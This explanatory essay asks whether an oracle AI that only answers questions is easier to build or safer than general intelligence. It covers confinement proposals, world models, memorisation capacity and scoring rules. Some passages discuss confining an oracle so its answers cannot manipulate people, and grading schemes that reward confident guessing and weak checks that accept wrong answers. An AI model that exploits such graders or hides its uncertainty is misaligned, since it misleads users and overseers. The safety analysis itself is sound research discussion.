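# Oracle AI: whether a system that only answers questions is easier to build, or safer, than general intelligence

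## What is an oracle AI, and what would it need to answer any question?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It does not send payments or move machinery, and any further effects come from people reading its answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, took up the idea in the 2000s as a way to use a very capable machine without letting it act freely. The EA Forum's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry, describes it as a proposed solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want.

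The word "oracle" has an older meaning in the theory of computation, where it is an imaginary black box that returns the solution to any instance of some fixed problem in one step, even a problem that no program can solve. A commenter on Arbital's *Oracle* complained that borrowing the term for question-answering machines suggests a misunderstanding of the original. The complaint is partly fair, because theorists don't have to build their black box and can ignore how it finds solutions. An oracle AI is a program on a computer, and most of the difficulty is in how it finds its answers.

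Oracles also differ in breadth. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes the superintelligent question-answerer of the safety literature from a "domain-specific oracle", a component that answers queries on one subject. Its example is the computer algebra system, software that solves equations and works out integrals. A universal oracle takes questions on any subject, and might answer them like a well-read adult or far better than any expert. It still could not answer literally any question. If no trace survives of what a Roman baker ate on a given morning, no machine will recover it. A reasonable requirement is that the system answer on every subject about as well as the evidence allows, with low confidence where the evidence is thin.

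### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with three other types of system. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A tool is ordinary software that does a job for its user and has no will of its own.

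Simple versions of all four types exist. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle, and mentions flight control systems as the sort of software people mean by tools. A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book proposed industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns (discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 15*). Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that can "act", as genies. The two products use much the same technology, and their types differ because of what their makers connect to the output.

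Bostrom thought the distinction between oracles and genies was blurry. A genie that is only ever told to answer questions behaves as an oracle, and an oracle asked for the easiest way to carry out a command can print step-by-step instructions or even the source code of a genie. He concluded that the types would ultimately make the same things possible but allow different precautions, and that the great attraction of an oracle is that its owners can confine it. Arbital goes further and classifies oracles as a subtype of genie.

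An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome. A sovereign is clearly an agent, and so is a genie while it works on a command. Whether an oracle is an agent is disputed. Grace notes that an oracle might be a kind of tool, or a tightly constrained agent that can act only by answering.

### Limited output, no goals, general competence

People discussing oracle AI often conflate three properties: producing only answers, having no goals, and being competent in every domain. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

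A chess program that prints a recommended move has limited output but none of the other listed properties. It searches for winning lines of play, which counts as a goal, and it is useless outside chess. A washing machine has no goals, since nothing inside it represents clean clothes or compares ways of getting them, but it acts on the world directly and does only one job. An ordinary office worker has general competence, but also has goals and can act on the world directly. Grace makes the same point by saying that her reader would count as a sovereign AI if the reader were artificial.

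An AI that only answers questions may still have goals, because limiting its output does not determine how it arrives at its answers. The most common mistake is to assume that limited output rules goals out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, reports that people who reinvent the oracle idea usually begin by claiming that the machine would need no goals because it would just answer questions.

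Luke Muehlhauser published a taxonomy, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, that divides oracles mainly by whether they have goals. As LessWrong's *Oracle AI* summarises it, "true oracular AIs" have the goal of giving people the information they ask for and nothing more. "Oracular non-AIs" have no goals and come in three loose varieties: advisors, which work out what people ought to do; question-answerers, which gather data and compute a reply to a particular question; and predictors, which take a body of data and return probabilities for future data. The names are a little unfortunate, because they make a system without goals a non-AI by definition, however much it can do. The definition doesn't settle whether such a system could answer hard questions on every subject.

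### How the idea developed

LessWrong credits Bostrom with the name, and the EA Forum says that he "apparently" first suggested the idea too. The qualifier is reasonable, because the proposal was already familiar in conversation by 2008. In an essay that year, Yudkowsky wrote that someone proposes it "every now and then", and objected that a machine needs goals to decide how to think. He added in a comment under the essay that he reconsidered the concept every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would provide.

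Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, then wrote about the idea. An institute draft, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and interacts with people only through text messages. It gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name. The draft refers readers to a 2011 version of a longer paper, *Thinking inside the box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which appeared in 2012. The longer paper surveyed methods of controlling an oracle and cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AI systems. Bostrom's book brought the idea to a much wider readership in 2014.

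In later, more technical work, Sarma and Hay turned to mathematics because they wanted problems that people could start on immediately. They thought consumer question-answering systems were a poor subject for rigorous analysis because their machinery varied so much. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, worked on natural language, while Wolfram Alpha drew on a large curated store of structured data.

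### State, action, reward and policy

We can describe more exactly what an oracle does using four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. Suppose a town council asks its oracle, "Will the river flood the market square this week?"

The state is the situation in which the system must choose, which here includes the question and any other information it has. The action is the answer it gives. The reward is a number that measures how good that answer was. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each possible answer a probability.

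Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to "yes", 0.3 to "no" and 0.2 to "rivers often flood". The square does flood, and the scoring rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. If training raises the probability of "yes" to 0.8, the expected reward rises to 0.8. Real training does this over many questions at once. It searches for a policy $\pi$ that maximises $E[R(s,a)]$, where $s$ is a state, $a$ is an answer drawn from the policy in that state, and $R$ is the reward. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* also describes the general aim as learning a policy that maximises expected reward.

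To answer the council's question, a system must hold or be able to fetch information that the question doesn't contain, such as the height of the river, the rain upstream and the condition of the flood wall. This information is called the world state. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws a question-answering system whose reward depends on the query, the answer and how the world turns out, which in this example means whether the square floods. The diagram includes an arrow from the answer back to the world, because people read answers and may act on them. If the council reads "yes", it may build a barrier that keeps the square dry.

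In this simple picture the oracle takes one action and the exchange is over. An agent on a long project takes many. Each action changes the state in which it must choose the next, and what counts is the total reward at the end. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "agent" for any system that learns a policy, even one that acts only once. The debate about oracles uses the word in the narrower sense given above.)

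### What "AI-complete" means

People who claim that a universal oracle would be as hard to build as general intelligence traditionally call the task AI-complete. A problem is AI-complete if it is so hard that a system able to solve it could probably solve the other main problems of AI as well. General intelligence, often shortened to AGI, is the ability to learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, including acting on long projects.

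The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from the study of how hard problems are for computers. NP is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is credited with carrying the idea over to AI in the 1980s. The usual citation for this is Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper on what AI could do for the study of international relations. By 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, listed the term, with vision and natural language as examples.

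"AI-complete" began as an informal way of calling a problem too hard, and its use has mostly stayed informal. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to define it precisely. He imagines a function that takes in a string of text and returns what the human best suited to the task would return. AI problems are those this function can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time, meaning that the work of conversion grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Yampolskiy first argues that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, is AI-complete because an examiner can pose any AI problem as a question. Question answering is then AI-complete too, because a machine that answers as people do could supply the replies in a Turing test, provided that questions may refer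 back to earlier ones.

The proof is short because, by definition, every problem in the class takes text as input and gives text as output, so it is already a question with an answer. The proof does not cover tasks that don't fit that form.

Cognitive Medium expresses doubt that any narrow problem is AI-complete. A program that translated difficult mathematics books perfectly might in some sense contain a deep understanding of mathematics, but its owners still could not ask it for a proof, because it only translates books. The note summarizes this as "Interface matters." This is a good objection to calling translation AI-complete, but it has less force against a universal oracle, whose interface accepts requests for proofs as well as translations.

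### The argument from three demands

The case for the difficulty of a universal oracle rests on three things it would need, and it runs as follows.

1. Questions can be about anything, so a universal oracle must hold, or be able to fetch, a vast world state.
2. Training it takes a reward signal that can tell good answers from bad ones on every subject.
3. Most questions have no stored answer, so the system must search for what is relevant and reason from it in several steps.
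4. A system that meets these three demands has general intelligence, or very nearly.

Therefore, building a universal oracle is as hard as building general intelligence.

The parts of this argument come from different sources, and no single author seems to have put them together in this form. The oldest part is the requirement for a world state. Shapiro's 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted by Yampolskiy, stated that "encyclopedic knowledge is required to understand natural language", and the Jargon File attributed the failures of its day partly to the amount of context that vision and language seemed to need.

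The requirement for a reward signal comes partly from Bostrom, who observed that an oracle for open-ended questions would need some metric to rank possible truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are. His metric ranks answers that are already true, whereas the training signal in the premise above must also separate true answers from false ones.

Yudkowsky wrote that an oracle needs search and reasoning to plan how it acquires knowledge, distil what it takes in, and choose its answer from all possible responses. The last point is close to Bostrom's remark that building a fully general question-answerer in natural language is an AI-complete problem. He reasoned that anyone who could build one could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions.

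The argument depends mostly on that last premise. Listing what a system needs does not show how hard it is to build. A bakery and a steelworks both need a furnace, raw materials and trained staff, but a bakery is much easier to set up. Answering questions is one of the intellectual tasks people do, so anyone who had built a general intelligence would already have most of an oracle. The dispute is over whether an oracle could be built sooner or more cheaply.

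The claim that an oracle able to answer any question is as hard to build as general intelligence is a comparison, so it would hold even if both turned out to be easy. Rapid progress on question answering therefore does not refute it. A system that answered well on every subject but could not complete a long project would be evidence against it.

### Hard to build and hard to make safe

The information, training and reasoning described above are what it takes to build an oracle that answers well. Making an oracle safe is a separate problem, which is how to use it without its answers misleading people, manipulating them or giving them something ruinous.

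Calling a problem "AI-complete" means that solving it is as hard as building general intelligence. Yudkowsky coined "FAI-complete" by analogy, with FAI standing for "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that shares humane values. He argued that an oracle that could correctly answer a request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing would have to contain a solution to the whole problem of Friendly AI.

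*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls a safe oracle "strictly easier" than a safe autonomous AI because people with violently opposed values could still agree on what a safe oracle would be. This is a reason to expect that specifying what the machine should do would be easier, but not that the machine would need less knowledge or reasoning skill. Bostrom thought a general oracle was AI-complete, but he still saw a case for making the first superintelligence an oracle, because its goal might be simpler to specify and its owners could more easily confine it.

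## How much of the world would it have to represent?

The argument from three demands starts from the claim that a universal oracle must hold, or be able to fetch, a vast world state. How vast depends on which of two meanings "world state" has. It can mean the information needed to answer one question, which is perhaps fifteen facts for the council's question about the market square. It can also mean a full model of the world, from which a system could derive the answer to any question.

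To answer one question $q$, a system needs the probability of each possible answer $a$ given the relevant evidence $e$, $P(a \mid q, e)$. A full model is a probability distribution $P(w)$ over every way $w$ the world might be. Anyone with this distribution and unlimited time could calculate the answer to every question.

The argument depends on the oracle needing a full model of the world. A council clerk can gather the input for one question with a telephone and a filing cabinet, without a representation of everything. A defender of the argument can reply that the oracle doesn't choose its questions, so it has to be ready for all of them. That is true, but a clerk with access to a good library is also ready for a great many questions. If "be able to fetch" includes looking things up in the library, the requirement is much easier to meet than it sounds.

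A system can answer questions with far less than $P(w)$. A language model answers using the question, any documents that a search program has fetched, and whatever training has stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Only the parameters stay the same from one question to the next, so if the system contains anything like a full model of the world, it must be in them.

### Thirty facts about a town

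Suppose the council's oracle has to keep track of thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the river is high, whether the flood wall has a crack, whether the pump is running, and whether the square floods. Each combination is one possible state of the town, so a table of their probabilities would have $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824, entries. Every further fact would double the size of the table.

Most of that table is waste, because most facts have no direct bearing on each other. Suppose that flooding in the square depends directly on only the river, the wall and the pump. Those have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so eight numbers are enough: the probability of a flood when the river is high, the wall has a crack and the pump is off, and likewise for the other seven. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, and the dependencies never run in a circle, thirty facts need at most 30 × 8 =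 240 numbers. The probability of any complete state is then a product of thirty factors:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_{30}) = \prod_{i=1}^{30} P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i))$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the facts on which $x_i$ directly depends. Statisticians call this arrangement a Bayesian network, and it contains all the information in the billion-entry table. The saving relies on each fact depending directly on only a few others. A fact that depended directly on ten others would need 1,024 numbers, and a house price probably depends on more than ten things.

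Storing fewer numbers does not reduce the computation needed to answer a question. Suppose the square has flooded and the council wants to know whether the wall has a crack. The direct method is to add up the probabilities of every combination of the other 28 facts, about 268 million combinations, once with a crack and once without. A laptop can do that. With 300 facts, the network would still need only 2,400 numbers, but each sum would have $2^{298}$ terms, or about $5 \times 10^{89}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

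If the dependencies form a chain or a tree, a program can take a shortcut by dealing with one fact at a time, which keeps the work small. But no known shortcut works for every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Suppose a logic puzzle has many on-off switches and a list of conditions, each of which mentions three switches. Deciding whether any setting of the switches meets every condition is a standard NP-complete problem. The puzzle can be written as a network in which each switch is a coin toss, each condition is a fact that depends on its three switches, and a chain of further facts records whether all the conditions so far hold. No fact depends directly on more than three others, yet the last fact in the chain has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for exact inference would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem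 in NP. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is hard in this sense.

So a world state can be compact, but it may still be impossible to compute exact answers from it. Real systems approximate, as people do. One standard method is to average many random samples from the model. The estimate improves with more samples, although rare events may require an enormous number. This doesn't distinguish an oracle from general intelligence, since an agent planning a flood defence would need to do the same calculations.

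### How much people have written

"All human knowledge" has no agreed size, but researchers have estimated the size of the part that people have published as text. They usually count it in tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 English words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the text on the indexed web from the size of Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion pages. At an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Its estimate for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, is 3,100 trillion.

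Much of this text is junk or repetition. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the "effective stock" of text for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion. Most of the increase came from two findings, that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated collections and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

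The effective stock is a slightly misleading measure of knowledge because it counts text again when a model trains on it again, and repetition adds no new facts. According to the revised paper, between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. The indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, so that leaves very roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text.

Training sets are still smaller than this, but no longer tiny in comparison. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), which examines outdated medical knowledge in language models, lists training sets of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V3, about 15 trillion for Llama 3.3 and up to 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion.

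Just storing the text is easy. At four bytes per token, the indexed web takes up about 2,000 terabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard drives.

### How much a language model can store

Fitting knowledge into parameters is more difficult. To measure how much fits, researchers train models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can only do well by memorizing. They then count the bits it has stored, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits using invented biographies when the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for its own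 family of models. The figure evidently depends a good deal on the training and the method of counting.

In the newest study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a fixed rate. They trained models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 passes over each fact and an extensive search for the best training settings, to find how wide a one-layer network had to be to memorize everything. Width is the length of the list of numbers that the network uses to represent each item. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If the same were true of the whole model, it could memorize many more facts with very little increase in size.

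It can't be true of the whole model, at least not for random facts. Basareh and colleagues separately count the table that holds a list of numbers for each vocabulary item, and this table grew with the dataset. Also, whatever the training method, a parameter stored in 16 bits of memory cannot hold more than 16 bits of facts. Their result is still a good reason to think earlier studies undertrained their models and so underestimated capacity.

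*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of commercial models from how many obscure facts they could recall. It put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the central estimate gives a capacity of one to two terabytes, about a thousandth of the plain text on the indexed web. This comparison is rough because the bits-per-parameter rate was measured on small models and is applied here to a model thousands of times larger, and because ordinary text is so repetitive that its facts take up much less room than its words.

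Individual facts take little space to store. As Li points out, the year in which an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, because there are only about 500 plausible years. A model with a trillion parameters, each storing 2 bits, would have room for over 200 billion such years, not counting the space needed to record which institution each belongs to. Lu and colleagues estimated earlier that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. That estimate is probably too high, because they stopped training well before recall had levelled off. The largest open model in Li's sample already has more than a trillion parameters.

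Even so, the number of facts a model knows depends predictably on its size. Li asked models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. In the most obscure tier, the best models scored only 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Li's explanation is that a fact such as a founding year cannot be worked out from anything else, so no improvement in method will reduce the space needed to store it.

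A system that stores knowledge about every subject doesn't have to use all of it on every question. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted the factual recall of such models better than the number used per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

### Looking things up instead

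An oracle doesn't have to store facts it can look up, so a small model with good access to documents might do as well as a larger one. Zhai (2025) argues in *Information Retrieval for Artificial General Intelligence* that a language model shouldn't use parameters to store weather data or sports statistics, because a search engine can supply them more efficiently and leave those parameters free for what it can't retrieve. Zhai adds that search is the only practical way to get current information, such as a share price, and that retrieving the original documents lets users check an answer.

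Zhai offers no measurements for this argument, but Li's work lends it some support. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions do compress. Li cites a finding that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard reasoning tests. If reasoning keeps fitting into less space while facts don't, it makes sense to keep the reasoning in the model and the facts in a library. Researchers have built systems like this for years. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) drew on a text collection of about 5 trillion tokens, more than two-thirds of it from books.

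A system can store a fact and still fail to find it when it matters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) showed this for facts stored in a model's parameters, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When given the passage leading up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of them. The paper then tested the same facts with differently worded questions, some of them reversed. For example, a model might correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. When the models answered without first working through the problem, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. Letting them work through it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

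Searching a library has a similar problem. Suppose the council asks whether its flood wall will hold. An engineer would look for records of water seeping underneath it, because that is a common way for such walls to fail. Someone who had never heard of seepage would not think to search for it, and might not see why it mattered if a report mentioned it. A small model therefore still needs enough background knowledge to request the right documents and judge what it gets back. How small it could be is an empirical question. But the reply considerably weakens the claim that a universal oracle must hold a vast world state, since most of that state is particular facts, which are the easiest part to keep outside the model.

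### What nobody has written down

A system can look up only what somebody has recorded in a place it can access. Tacit skill is the most familiar kind of knowledge that goes unrecorded. A potter can throw a bowl without being able to explain fully how, so reading can't teach the whole skill. This matters less for an oracle than for a robot, because an oracle only has to answer in words. It would still matter for a question like "Why do my bowls keep cracking?", which an experienced potter might answer by handling the clay.

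A great deal of text is private. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimated that stored email comes to about 1,200 trillion tokens and stored instant messages to about 650 trillion, together more than three times the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues left these out of their count because using them would raise legal problems and because rival companies hold them on separate platforms. Most speech is never recorded. Educating Silicon estimated that people speak and write about 150 trillion tokens a day, enough to match the indexed web in under four days.

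Stored knowledge lacks current facts simply because training has to stop at some date. *Facts Fade Fast* gives training cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama 3.3. Search can fill this gap if someone has published the news, but the council can't use it to learn that the pump failed ten minutes ago unless the pump has a sensor.

An oracle would find it harder to supply the results of experiments that nobody has run. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that recommends one of two treatments to patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. From experience, the AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, and the AI has to work out which treatment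 is better for them.

The records don't settle which treatment works better for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the data equally well. In one model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the other treatment for 80%. In the other model, the first treatment works for 80% and the other for 40%. They built the models to show how little an observer can infer about an AI's beliefs from its past behavior, but an oracle learning from medical records would face the same problem. More records of the same kind would not help. The oracle would need a trial of the second drug or more knowledge of how the body works.

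This limits what anyone can expect of an oracle, since a doctor with the same records could not answer either. The oracle should reply that the evidence leaves both possibilities open, and perhaps suggest which trial to run.

### Questions about people

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that the difficulty of a question depends more on its subject than on the amount of information involved. They thought questions about economics, politics or language are likely to be AI-complete, because answering them requires modelling people. They contrasted these with the questions a narrow technical oracle would handle. A theorem prover, for example, works from a few axioms and doesn't need a model of what people want.

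The contrast is sound at the extremes, but many useful questions fall in between. An engineer could answer "How thick must the flood wall be?" Answering "What is the cheapest way to strengthen it?" also requires knowledge of wages and contractors, and "Will the residents put up with the building work?" is entirely about people. A universal oracle would be asked all of these questions.

I̶t is less clear that modelling people makes a question AI-complete.

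Of the abilities thought to require general intelligence, language is the one where AI has progressed most. Zhai credits current systems with human-level proficiency in understanding and producing language, but still treats general intelligence as a distant goal. If both judgments are right, handling language well was not AI-complete. Economics and politics are different, because people are bad at forecasting them too. Experts may fail to predict the next recession because the evidence is too thin, in which case general intelligence wouldn't help. The claim that answering a question requires general intelligence is strongest for questions that people answer well by understanding each other, such as what a negotiator will accept.

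Researchers also disagree about how much of the world a world model has to cover. A world model is a representation that predicts how the world is, how it changes and what actions would do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines it modestly, as a stable and updatable representation of "some set of entities within some slice of the world", and compares what he means to a physics engine. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks this kind of emphasis on the physical world is too narrow. He considers world models as guardrails that would block harmful outputs from another AI system, and argues that they must also cover the social and mental worlds because the harm often comes about through people. He thinks Yoshua Bengio probably intends the same breadth for his proposed "Scientist AI", whose world model gives several possible answers with probabilities.

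Worden calls this a daunting research challenge. A good physical theory accounts for a lot of data with a few assumptions, and scientists know roughly where it stops working. Social theories rarely meet either standard, so he suggests using ones that make modest predictions and spread their probabilities widely. That would often be enough for an oracle, because an answer like "between 30% and 60% of residents will object" is useful when the evidence doesn't support anything more precise.

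Worden's account of conversation makes a stronger case for including people in the oracle's model of the world. When one person tells another "he will come", the listener works out who "he" is from their common ground, Worden's term for what both of them know and can see, including what each knows about the other. If Worden is right, even an oracle that answers only technical questions needs some model of the person asking, unless its users write their questions in a formal language.

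Calderon and colleagues found that their models could complete nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, which is hard to reconcile with Worden's claim that language models have no world model and no facts, only patterns of words. Bellot and colleagues also cite growing evidence that language models learn world models, along with a proof that a causal world model describes any AI able to solve tasks in many environments. Worden's argument about trust is better. He compares neural networks to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program might pass every test, but nobody could prove that its next answer would be right. This is a reason to doubt that engineers could certify a neural network as a safe oracle, but such a network might still represent enough of the world to answer well.

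## How can answers be scored when the truth can be checked?

A system can hold a lot of information about the world and still answer badly. The reward signal that trains it depends on an accuracy metric, a rule for scoring answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called accuracy an AI-complete problem in its own right. A useful answer must be true, relevant to the question and understandable to the person asking. Relevance and understandability depend on human concepts, which are hard to program.

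If someone asks who won an election, the oracle might reply with a list of atoms that is true but in which nobody could find the winner. Loaded questions cause a different problem. If a resident asks whether the council has stopped neglecting the flood wall, and the council never neglected it, both "yes" and "no" are misleading. A rule that penalizes every false statement also makes "undetermined" the safe reply to almost any question about the future.

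The paper's partial remedy is to ask for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. "Will the river flood the market square this week?" can't be answered with a list of atoms, and "70%" is a more useful answer than "undetermined". A week later, anyone can check the square and score the forecast. The remedy is only partial because a person must first use human concepts to choose an event worth asking about and decide how much water counts as a flood.

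### Scoring a probability

Some ways of scoring probabilities encourage exaggeration. Suppose the oracle believes the chance of a flood this week is 70%. Its penalty is the distance between its forecast and the outcome, where a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100%, its expected penalty is 0.30, so training would push it toward false certainty.

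Squaring the distance removes the problem. The squared penalty is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950. If the oracle reports a probability $q$, its expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

The expected loss is lowest when $q$ is 0.7. Reporting 70% gives 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

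The Brier score also rewards knowledge. If the square floods one week in ten, a system that reports 10% every week loses 0.09 on average, and a system that always knows which week it will be loses nothing. Nobody has to inspect the system's beliefs or know the "real" probability. The trainers need only the outcome, although they may have to wait a long time for it. A forecast about the year 2100 can't train anything today. (The calculation also assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome.)

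### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most questions call for an answer in words, and the simplest way to grade one is to give 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule always favors guessing, because "I don't know" scores 0 while any guess with some chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. The paper argues that this is why language models still hallucinate, or confidently produce plausible falsehoods, after training meant to stop it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

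Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ then expects

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the later version corrects.) A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it would expect 0.2, so it should answer.

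The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer adds 1 point and each error subtracts 1, o4-mini scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

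Telling a model the rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their prompts to four leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

In smaller models, abstention may depend much more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

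Ordinary code outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. As it should, this system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one collection of trivia questions and tested the system on another, it sometimes scored worse than a system that never answered. This is a serious difficulty for a universal oracle, which would constantly face subjects for which nobody had adjusted its estimates.

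### Training on answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often easy even when finding it is hard. Trainers can therefore give a model a problem and let it make several attempts. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that it frees trainers from having to show the model how to reach the answer.

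*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to check answers in different subjects: algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, tests for code, database lookups for facts, and wins and losses for games. A database lookup works only if somebody has already recorded the answer. A proof checker can mark a proof that nobody has found before, so it can still be used to train a system that has become better than its teachers. Forecasts can also be scored without anyone knowing the answer in advance, because the outcome eventually becomes known.

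Even simple checkers make mistakes. They can accept a wrong answer, as when a faulty program passes a weak set of tests. The *Guide* describes this as the only way to fail, but checkers can also reject correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a problem but writes the answer in an unexpected format. Some benchmarks therefore use another language model to decide whether, say, 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Rare success is another difficulty, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

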